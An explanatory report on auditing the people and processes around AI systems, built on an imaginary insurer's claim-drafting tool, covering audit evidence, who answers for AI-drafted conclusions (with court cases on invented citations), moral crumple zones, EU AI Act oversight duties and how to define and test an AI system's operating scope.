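# Auditing the people and processes around an AI system: who answers for its outputs, what it may be used for, and whether anyone questions it

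## What does an audit examine besides the AI model?

In an audit, an independent examiner systematically checks evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Organisations audit their accounts, computer security and legal compliance, and researchers, regulators and companies now audit artificial intelligence too. An AI audit can cover the model, which is the trained program that turns an input into an output. It can also cover the software that supplies the model's inputs and records its activity, the staff who check its outputs, and the managers who decide what to use it for.

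An audit also examines the people and processes around a model, because a model can pass every technical test and still cause harm. This can happen when nobody is responsible for its outputs, when staff use it for work that nobody approved, or when the people who are supposed to check it lack the time or authority to object.

### The parts of an audit

An imaginary insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims. Its policy requires a claims handler to read and approve each draft before the decision letter goes out.

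That policy is an audit criterion, a rule, policy or standard against which an auditor compares what actually happens. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, says in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) that auditors may take criteria from laws, published standards, or the organisation's own policies and processes. ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact and other information that is relevant to the criteria and can be verified.

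The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, calls the existing state of affairs the "condition" in its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). A gap between the criterion and the condition is a potential finding. The auditor then works out why the gap exists, what damage it does or could do, and how urgently managers should deal with it. The IIA's 2025 practice guide, *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, gives an example from an accounts department. Staff there are supposed to match every invoice to a purchase order and a delivery record before paying, but auditors discover that they often skip the match to save time. Although the example mentions no actual loss, the guide suggests rating this finding "high" because the habit makes mistakes and fraud more likely and could lead to substantial losses.

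The IIA wants audit evidence to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Evidence is sufficient if another informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. It is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, and when something else corroborates it. A handler saying "I always read them" is therefore weak evidence by itself. If the insurer keeps no record of who approved what, the auditor must decide whether to report the lack of records as a finding in itself.

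If the board and senior managers have not set an adequate standard, the IIA has auditors work with them to define one. This is sensible but awkward, because the auditors then judge the company against a standard they helped write. The situation is probably common with a technology this new.

The search for a root cause is, at its simplest, a matter of repeatedly asking why. Suppose handlers approve drafts unread because their manager counts letters per hour, and the manager counts letters because the budget for the AI system assumed that each handler would clear three times as many claims. A recommendation to remind handlers of the policy would not address that assumption. Management, not the auditor, is responsible for carrying out recommendations. The auditor finishes with a conclusion about the whole activity, in which one serious finding can outweigh many minor ones.

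### Evaluations, inspections and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for outside audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It also defines several terms that people often confuse. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. Assessment covers both, and an audit is an assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims in order to give assurance.

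Assurance here means the degree of justified confidence that an audit gives to those who rely on it. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance, depending on how much checking the auditor did and when. Brundage and colleagues propose grading assurance on four AI Assurance Levels.

In a model evaluation, the insurer might run the model on a thousand old claims and find that 960 of its drafts agree with an expert's decision. An auditor can use that result as evidence, but also needs to know whether the company decided beforehand what score was good enough, whether the old claims resemble the ones arriving now, and what anyone did about the other forty drafts. The auditor can also check the company's safety case, if it has written one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

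An inspection after a failure starts from a known harm, such as a wrongly refused claim that reached the newspapers, and works backwards to explain it. Auditors mostly sample ordinary days, when nothing has visibly gone wrong, so they have a chance of catching a bad habit before it does damage. But they can miss the rare event that an inspection would start from. In practice the two overlap. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes ad hoc reviews, which auditors begin after an incident or a sudden change. Such a review can report within six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance.

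### Model, system and governance

Some well-known audits of AI looked only at outputs. In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, examined COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, cite ProPublica's work as an audit that revealed systemic racial bias against defendants of colour. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues introduced SMACTR, a framework for auditing from inside the company that attaches audit documents to each phase of a system's development. Brackmann, in *Keeping AI in Check*, faults the framework for taking too little account of outside groups and of companies' existing governance structures. In 2023 Jakob Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, in three layers.

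Gomez and colleagues divide audit work into model, system and governance levels. They had frontier AI developers in mind, but the division suits an insurer just as well.

| Level | What auditors examine | A question for the insurer | What the answer leaves open | How fast findings go stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's behaviour and capabilities | How often does the model invent a fact about a claim? | Whether anyone would notice the invention | Fast |
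| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Could staff trace every letter that repeats a known error? | How often the model errs, and whether the company should use it at all | At a moderate pace |
| Governance | Decision rights, oversight, routes for raising concerns | Which manager approved the tool for injury claims, and on what evidence? | Whether the technical controls work | Slowly |

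The stakes are higher at a frontier AI developer. A model-level audit might test whether people can get around the filters for harmful output. A system-level audit might check whether the response team can contain an incident under real conditions. A governance-level audit might find that managers released a model without the safety sign-off that company rules require.

Gomez and colleagues regard model-level audits as the most direct, since they deal with the source of the risk. These audits are also the most expensive, because they need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks and developers change the model. Governance audits rely on interviews, documents and walk-throughs of a process, so they cost the least and their findings stay current longest. But interviews and documents are much better evidence of what an organisation has decided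 to do than of what its staff do when they are busy.

### On paper and in practice

A control is any action that an organisation takes to manage a risk, such as the insurer's sign-off rule. Auditors judge a control's design effectiveness, which is whether it would work if people followed it, and its operating effectiveness, which is whether people do follow it and it does work. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as an audit of both (AICPA, 2019).

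The insurer's rule looks reasonable as designed, because someone who knows about claims reads every draft before a customer does. But the auditor finds in the software's logs that, across several thousand letters, the gap between a draft appearing on a handler's screen and the handler clicking "approve" is about two seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a handler barely gets past the greeting. Every letter still has a sign-off, so an auditor who only counted sign-offs would report full compliance.

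The timing is strong evidence but not conclusive, because handlers might read drafts in a preview window that the log doesn't record, or study them in the morning and approve them in a batch after lunch. So the auditor watches a few handlers work, interviews others without their manager in the room, and asks an experienced colleague to re-read a sample of approved letters. If those letters contain many mistakes that any attentive reader would have caught, the control fails in operation. Slower approvals would not prove that the control works, because people who read every word can still approve mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, despite evidence against it.

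The fault can also lie in the design of the review. Suppose handlers spend the required five minutes on each draft, but the screen shows them only the draft and not the customer's file. They are following the rule, but they have no way to notice that the model invented the date of an accident. The company has to change what handlers see, because more diligence won't help.

These tests are possible only if the company kept the logs, so they depend on the system's auditability. Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes for developing and running it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. They distinguish it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system works and reaches its decisions. Even if its makers could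 not explain the insurer's model, an auditor could use saved names, times and drafts to check the approvals. A company could also publish a long description of its model but keep no record of who approved what.

Poor record-keeping is a common obstacle to audits. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry tend to treat documentation as time-consuming and optional. The European Union's AI Act will require technical documentation and system logs for high-risk systems once those duties take effect. But an auditor checking the sign-off rule needs records of what both the software and the reviewer did, and system logs may not cover the reviewer.

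### Who carries out the audit

An internal audit is carried out on behalf of the organisation being audited, either by its own staff or by outsiders it hires. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British bank that began with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. ISO divides external audits into those by customers and other interested parties and those by independent certifiers and public authorities.

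Internal auditors report to the board and should have unrestricted access to company information, but outsiders tend to distrust them, partly because, as Verma and colleagues note, companies seldom share the results. External auditors have more credibility but usually have less access. Brackmann points out that some can reach only a model's outputs, through the same kind of interface that customers use, while companies withhold training data and development records as trade secrets. This restriction probably limits an audit of people and processes more than an audit of the model, because an outsider can learn a fair amount about a model by using it but has no comparable way to learn how long the insurer's handlers spend on a draft, or who objected at the meeting where managers approved the tool.

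The three lines model distinguishes internal auditors from the many other people in an organisation who check things. One line consists of the people who do the work and manage its results. Another consists of those who oversee risk and who advise and challenge the people doing the work. Internal auditors form the remaining line and audit the other two. The model was originally called the "three lines of defense", which the Journal of Accountancy summarises as management control, risk monitoring and independent assurance. The IIA revised it in 2020 and, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, again in July 2026. Protecht, a risk-management vendor, finds the latest version not materially different from the 2020 one.

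At the insurer, the claims handlers and their manager do the work. A compliance officer wrote the sign-off rule and monitors error rates. The handler who approves a draft is a reviewer, a person whose job includes checking AI output before anyone relies on it. That checking is part of the work, so it isn't an independent check on the work. The compliance officer can't independently judge the sign-off rule either, having written it. Internal auditors have the same problem if they helped build what they now examine. Gomez and colleagues see this as a real danger at AI companies, where the people with enough technical knowledge to audit a control may be the ones who designed it, and they point to cooling-off periods as a safeguard.

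### From one part to the whole

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. Applied to people and processes, this means judging an entire organisation from a test of one part. The insurer's managers would make this error if they told the board that claims handling is sound because the model agreed with experts on 960 claims out of 1,000. Even if that score is accurate, it doesn't cover the letters that handlers approve in two seconds, or a branch office that has started using the tool on a type of claim absent from the test.

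Someone who starts with governance can make the same mistake. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, suffered a major data breach in 2017. Gomez and colleagues recount that investigators found the company had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. Anyone who judged the company's security by its paperwork would have been wrong.

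Brundage and colleagues trace risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and note that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it to the public. They conclude that auditors should examine the whole organisation. However, Gomez and colleagues rate audits that combine all the levels as the most expensive in total, although shared planning and evidence might offset some of the cost. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may cover only one domain if other audits cover the rest. That seems a fair compromise, as long as auditors word their conclusions so that nobody reads a test of one part as a verdict on the others.

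On the human side, a model test leaves mainly three questions unanswered. Who answers for a conclusion, whether a person or the AI drafted it? What use did the organisation approve the system for, and is anyone using it for something else? Who questions the output, and do they have enough time and standing to change the result?

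## Who answers for a conclusion that an AI system produced?

Suppose the imaginary insurer refuses a claim because the customer reported the accident too late, and the date in the refusal letter is wrong. The AI system invented the date, and a claims handler approved the draft. The customer asks who is responsible.

### Four kinds of responsibility

This question has several correct answers, because people use "responsible" for at least four things. It can mean reading the file and reaching the conclusion, approving the conclusion so that others may rely on it, or having to explain it to a customer, a regulator or a judge. It can also mean legal liability, where a person or company may have to pay damages or a fine.

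When handlers wrote the letters themselves, the same person usually did the work, approved it and could explain it, and the insurer paid if it was wrong. Explaining it took little extra work, because the handler had to read the file to write the letter. Now somebody else's software reaches the conclusion and drafts the letter, and a handler approves it. A complaints officer who has never seen the draft replies to the customer, and the insurer still pays. Even if they all followed the rules, there might be nobody among them who knows where the date came from.

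An accountable person is the named human who must explain and answer for a conclusion, whoever or whatever drafted it. An organisation has some choice about who this is, but it can't choose the software. Matthew Kropp, who studies AI in the workplace at the BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, told Fortune (2026) that AI "can't be hired or fired" and that some human has to be responsible for the process. The accountable person need not be the one who pays for a mistake. For example, a handler can answer for a letter while the insurer bears the whole cost.

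The duty to explain may also fall on an organisation that lacks the means to do so. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, gives the example of a hiring filter that rejects a candidate. European law is getting better at settling which organisation had the legal duty, but that organisation often doesn't have the evidence to reconstruct the decision. The insurer could be in the same position if it rents its model from a supplier.

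### Invented citations in court

Courts have dealt with this problem unusually often, because lawyers file their work with a judge and opposing lawyers look up the citations. A language model can hallucinate, meaning it produces plausible but false output, which in legal research is often a case that never happened. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

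Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the count at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the final quarter by that date. The latest figures will probably rise somewhat as more decisions come to light. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem overall. In Britain, a barrister's separate tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

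These counts don't measure how often law firms fail to check their work. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no supervisor or colleague to catch a mistake. Even if the count of invented cases falls, it leaves out subtler errors, such as an argument that hurts the client.

The English High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) gives the fullest account of who must answer. It deals with two unrelated cases. In one, a law centre (a charity that gives legal help) sued a London council on behalf of a man who needed temporary housing. The barrister it hired, who was still in training, cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, and the court never established that she had. In the court's view, either she had included the fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

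The council's solicitor then wrote to say that nobody could find the cases. A paralegal at the law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies, and eventually received a draft reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She forwarded it to her supervising solicitor, who told her to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it. The law centre thus approved the explanation and adopted it as its own, although nobody there had verified it.

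The paralegal's name was on the email, but the court found that she was not at fault in any way, because internal emails and notes of phone calls proved that she had passed every question to her superiors and followed their instructions. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator over his inadequate response to the warning. It also referred the barrister to her regulator, and asked it to consider whether those responsible for her training had supervised her properly. Her chambers, the group of barristers she worked with, disputed her account of poor supervision. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

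In the other case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor put it before the court. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and one of the fakes bore the name of the judge who was reading it. The client accepted responsibility and tried to absolve his solicitor, but the High Court still held the solicitor responsible because a lawyer can't rely on a client for the accuracy of citations. It made no referral against another barrister, who had seen the material without noticing the fakes but had advised against the application and had not put the material before the court.

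The judges treated the duty to check AI research as an existing one. Lawyers who rely on such research must compare it with an authoritative source, whether they or a colleague used the AI, just as they must with a trainee's work or an internet search. The judges also said that leaders of the profession, such as managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. Courts in future cases will ask whether these leaders have done so.

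Professional bodies had already published plenty of guidance, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. In an auditor's terms, leaders have to show that their controls work in practice. A memo telling staff to check citations would hardly be enough if nobody verified that they did.

In 2026 Pinsent Masons, a large international law firm, wrote to a judge about a routine insolvency matter and relied on a rule that supposedly let the court free outgoing liquidators from liability. City AM's *Top City law firm slammed for 'misleading' AI letters sent to court* reports that the judge had never heard of the rule. A junior solicitor had drafted the letter with AI. According to Legal Cheek (2026), a legal news site, the tool had repeatedly warned the junior to check its output against authoritative sources. When the judge asked for an explanation, the junior used AI to write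 that too, and it was also wrong.

The High Court's resulting judgment, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), split responsibility much as the *Ayinde* judgment had. The judge thought the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process", according to Legal Futures' *Junior solicitor used AI to draft misleading letters to court*. But the junior stayed anonymous, while the supervising senior associate and partner gave evidence under their own names. The Law Gazette reports that both had failed to supervise the junior properly. Global Legal Post's *Judge admonishes Pinsent Masons over misleading letters drafted by junior lawyer* reports that the junior had apparently not told them about the AI, and that the judge decided against contempt proceedings. The firm reported itself to the regulator and agreed to pay the extra costs, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Another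 cautionary tale about AI "hallucinations" in legal research* (2026).

In September 2026 a disciplinary tribunal in England struck off a foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations in his own defence (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). The tribunal pointed to his repeated failure to verify what he submitted (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*).

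Three South African appeal judges agreed with an acting judge's decision about where two children should go to school, but found at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in the judgment. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that one of the judges considered the errors consistent with AI hallucinations and referred the acting judge to the body that regulates lawyers. It was unclear whether the commission that disciplines judges could deal with acting ones. So a conclusion can be right even when some of its stated reasons are fictitious, and an institution can give someone the power to decide without settling who can hold that person accountable.

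### Clients and customers

Most professions have no opponent whose job is to check their references. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. It had paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 for the review. The errors in it came to light because Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, happened to know the field and noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The government department maintained that the review's recommendations had not changed.

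The refund settled who should bear some of the cost. It doesn't show who at Deloitte checked the references, or whether anyone did. The department had also accepted and published the report, so the false citations got past at least two organisations. The defence that the recommendations still stand is reasonable but incomplete, because a client who pays for a review is mostly paying for reasons to believe its conclusions. A later section describes a similar problem at West Midlands Police, in England, involving a football match that an AI system invented.

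In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024. It held the company responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

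No employee had read or approved the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, but the airline was still liable. The amount was small and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few are likely to accept the airline's argument.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is meant to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work.

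Article 14 mostly concerns design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

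Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it appears to present a serious risk, suspend its use and tell the provider. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) lists the new dates.

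Even then, the two articles will leave much unsettled. They require somebody to oversee the system, but that person may supervise thousands of decisions without being able to explain any of them. Article 26 doesn't mention giving the overseer enough time, although an auditor could reasonably argue that "support" includes it. Many consequential systems also fall outside the high-risk category. For insurance, the Act lists pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies, so a tool that drafts letters about car accidents probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The insurer would then have to set its own standard or borrow the Act's.

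The EU has a separate code of practice on general-purpose AI, which frontier AI developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. A company that signs must define who is responsible for managing this risk at every level of the organisation. This includes who oversees the whole process, who owns the risks, who supports and monitors the owners, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are adequate. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

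The requirement to provide resources is sensible, because a risk owner without staff or computing power would be blamed for risks they could do little about. But Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for kinds of risk, so an auditor still has to ask who answers for a particular conclusion, such as the decision that a model is safe to release. A later section examines that decision.

### The moral crumple zone

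A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can play a similar role in an automated system. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

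In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

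Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company with a crime. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

This supports Elish's argument imperfectly, because the operator did have some control. The operator was looking at a phone for much of the trip, and the investigators concluded that someone watching the road would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators, and doing too little about complacency, which is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that nearly always works. Several parties contributed to the death, but only the operator was convicted of a crime.

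It would be a mistake for an organisation to respond to Elish by naming nobody and treating every failure as a failure of the system, and I think most auditors would agree. The legal cases show that a court or customer needs someone to question.

If everyone on a team shares responsibility for a letter, each can assume that somebody else read it. A named signatory has a reason to check it before signing, and to say so if they can't. A later section covers experiments on whether making reviewers accountable improves their work.

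Naming someone as answerable for a conclusion is fair only if they have the information it rests on, enough time to examine it, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse to sign without fearing for their job. Vincze (2026), in *Who's in control of your business?*, uses "accountability theater" to describe a reviewer who lacks the time, training or authority to challenge an AI-generated answer.

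The law centre's solicitor met most of these conditions. The council had told him plainly that the cases didn't exist, he could have searched for them free on a government website, and he could have refused to send the reply. He had little time, though, because his charity had few staff and many cases. The High Court acknowledged this but still referred him. The insurer's handler, who sees only the draft and has a target of several hundred letters a day, is in a much worse position. If the insurer names that handler as the accountable person, it has built a crumple zone. It should either change the handler's working conditions or name the manager who set the target.

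### Who gets the blame in 2026

*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of chief information security officers by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Between 15% and 19% of them, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for governing AI. In companies with revenue under $1 billion, the security chief most often had the job (26%). In those with $1 billion to $10 billion, it was most often the chief information officer (38%), who runs the company's technology, and in the largest it was a head of AI (22%). Only 73 security chiefs from the largest companies answered, so that last figure represents about 16 people.

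The person blamed for an AI system's errors doesn't always control the system. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52% of technology leaders surveyed by 8x8, a communications software company, hold the chief information officer accountable for AI agents' errors, even when others have control. *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (TechTarget, 2026) warns that security chiefs could also be blamed for incidents they can't prevent. Elish's idea seems to apply to these executives too, although they are better paid than test-car operators and have more power to object.

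Other surveys mostly find disagreement. Managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems fail (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*), and healthcare leaders were divided in another survey (Pennic, 2026, *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can't Agree Who Is Responsible*). Gaetano (2026, *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*) found studies that variously pointed to the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. In an IBM study of 1,000 executives, seven in ten reported unclear decision rights and accountability, and governance that couldn't keep up. Among workers, 28% blame their own mistakes on AI (Work AI Institute, 2026, *The Work AI Index*). Several of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products or advice, and the surveys ask different people different questions, so the exact percentages deserve little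 weight.

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide responsibility by giving 813 managers in finance and human resources documents containing deliberate errors. They told each manager that either an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex had drafted the documents. The managers then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their organisation's leaders and the AI system. Those who believed they had used a tool gave themselves 59 points on average and the AI 14.

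Calling the software an employee made no statistically significant difference across the sample. But among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisational charts, the label shifted about 9 points away from the manager and about 8 towards the AI. These managers also caught fewer errors. About 23% of the managers in the initial survey worked in such organisations, which would leave only around 60 of them for each version of the story, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. It is still plausible. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

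### Tracing outputs to a person

An auditor can test all this by sampling finished outputs, tracing each one to an accountable person, and asking that person to justify it from the evidence.

At the insurer, the auditor starts with letters that customers received, because drafts and policy documents can't show who allowed a letter to be sent. The list of letters should come from the mailing system, since a list from the claims department might leave out awkward ones. The auditor picks some letters at random to estimate how common a problem is, and adds others deliberately, such as refusals of large claims. Recent letters are best, because it isn't fair to expect a handler to remember one from months ago.

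For each letter, the auditor looks for the name of the person who approved it and checks that they had the authority. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in its playbook for managing AI risk that people add their contact details to the documents they work on, which can increase their sense of ownership. It also recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems with the names of the people involved. An inventory helps, but the person who owns a system may not be the one who answers for a particular output.

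Then the auditor meets the named handler, without their manager, and opens the customer's file. The handler may take a reasonable amount of time and look at anything in the file, since this isn't a memory test, but may not ask the AI for the reasons. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did something similar. According to the High Court's account, he asked ChatGPT to summarise the missing cases after he was ordered to produce them. For the letter in the opening example, a good answer would point to the accident report and its date, which would quickly reveal the mistake.

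| What the auditor finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The only name on record is a team or a shared login | Nobody in particular answers for the letter |
| The named handler says a colleague used their login | The approval records are unreliable |
| The handler can justify the letter from the file | Somebody can answer for this letter |
| The handler can only repeat the draft's reasoning | Approval probably took place without review, even if the decision was right |
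| The handler has no access to the file | The fault lies in the design of the review |
| The handler objected, and a manager overruled the objection | The manager should be the accountable person |

A clever handler who never read a letter can still come up with a justification for it when asked. The auditor should therefore compare the handler's explanation with records from the time of approval, such as notes, corrections to the draft, and the log of which documents the handler opened. If the log shows two seconds between draft and approval, a fluent explanation a month later shows only that the letter was defensible, not that the handler had read it before approving it.

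The size of the sample limits what the auditor can conclude. If 60 randomly chosen letters all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 5%. A rate just under 5% could still mean hundreds of failed letters a month at the insurer. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 letters with no failures. When no letter fails, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of letters checked. This calculation assumes that the letters are independent of one another, so the auditor would learn little about the rest of the department from 60 letters by the same two handlers.

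When a handler can't justify a letter, the auditor should check whether that person had the information, time, competence and authority to do better. If any of these was missing, the auditor should address the finding to whoever could have provided it. Otherwise the audit itself would shift the blame onto the handler.

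## How is an AI system's operating scope set, and how is use outside it found?

An auditor could object to a letter from the imaginary insurer even if the handler can justify it from the customer's file. Suppose the letter refuses compensation for a broken wrist, but the insurer tested and approved its drafting tool only for damage to cars. Nobody knows how often the model makes mistakes about injuries, so even if this letter is right, the insurer has no grounds for expecting the next one to be right.

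An AI system's operating scope is the set of tasks, users, data, tools and conditions for which an organisation has approved it. A scope guardrail is a rule or technical limit meant to keep use and actions inside that scope. For example, an organisation can forbid staff in its handbook to use the tool on injury claims, or it can set the software to block injury files. The software block still applies when a busy claims handler forgets the handbook rule.

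### Writing a scope that an auditor can test

The insurer's original one-sentence approval allowed the tool to "support claims staff in handling correspondence efficiently and responsibly". Nearly anything a handler might do with the tool fits that description, including the letter about the wrist, so the approval needs more detail to be testable.

| Element | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
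| Purpose | Support with correspondence | Draft decision letters on claims for damage to private cars, up to €10,000 |
| Users | Claims staff | Handlers who have passed the training course, each with their own login |
| Data | Relevant customer information | The claim file and the policy, but no medical records |
| Tools and permissions | Works with company systems | May read car claim files and save drafts; may not send letters, change files or make payments |
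| Conditions | Human oversight | A handler opens the file and approves each draft; drafting stops if logging fails |
| Excluded uses | Inappropriate uses | Injury claims, suspected fraud, complaints, assessing staff |
| Re-approval | Regular review | Any new model version, data source, tool, user group or type of claim; errors in more than 3% of a monthly sample; otherwise after twelve months |

An auditor can check the wording of the scope rule by giving two managers the same twenty entries from the tool's logs and asking each separately which ones were in scope. If they disagree about several, handlers can't fairly be expected to follow the rule, and any breach the auditor reports will lead to a dispute about what the rule means.

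The limits should also come from evidence. If the thousand old claims in the insurer's model test were all for car damage under €10,000, the ceiling should be €10,000. A ceiling of €50,000 would be just as easy to audit, but nobody would have a good reason to trust the tool with a €40,000 claim.

Excluded uses are worth listing even when the approved purpose is precise, because the list warns staff about tempting uses close to the approved one. A claims handler who has used the tool to draft forty letters about dented doors will naturally try it on the next claim, even if the driver was also hurt.

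The re-approval trigger is easy to leave out because nothing has changed yet on the day of approval. A review date alone isn't enough, since a December review would come ten months late if the supplier replaced the model in February.

A narrow scope has drawbacks too. Staff use a general-purpose chatbot for hundreds of small tasks that nobody could list in advance, and if the rules forbid most of them, some people will turn to private accounts that the company can't see. For such tools, it's probably better to base the scope on the consequences of each use. Staff might use the chatbot freely for notes and internal drafts, but need specific approval for anything that reaches a customer or affects somebody's claim, pay or job.

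### Intended purpose and the self-driving car

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales materials all define it, so a brochure that promises help with "any claim" could widen the legal purpose beyond what the manual describes. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Once those duties take effect, an insurer that used its letter-drafting tool to price health policies would have to meet them.

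An organisation's scope should normally be narrower than the provider's intended purpose, because the provider writes that for all its customers. For example, the provider may sell its tool for every kind of insurance claim, but an insurer that has tested it only on car claims would limit its scope to those.

Engineers who build self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a driving system should work, such as the type of road, the area, the weather and the time of day. Under definitions from SAE International, an engineering association, a car that drives itself without a human on standby must also be able to reach a safe state, such as parked at the roadside, when it leaves its domain. Office software rarely has an equivalent. If a handler gives the drafting tool an injury claim, it will usually produce a letter as fluent as any other. The insurer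 could instead have the software check the type of claim first and pass anything out of scope to a handler without drafting a letter.

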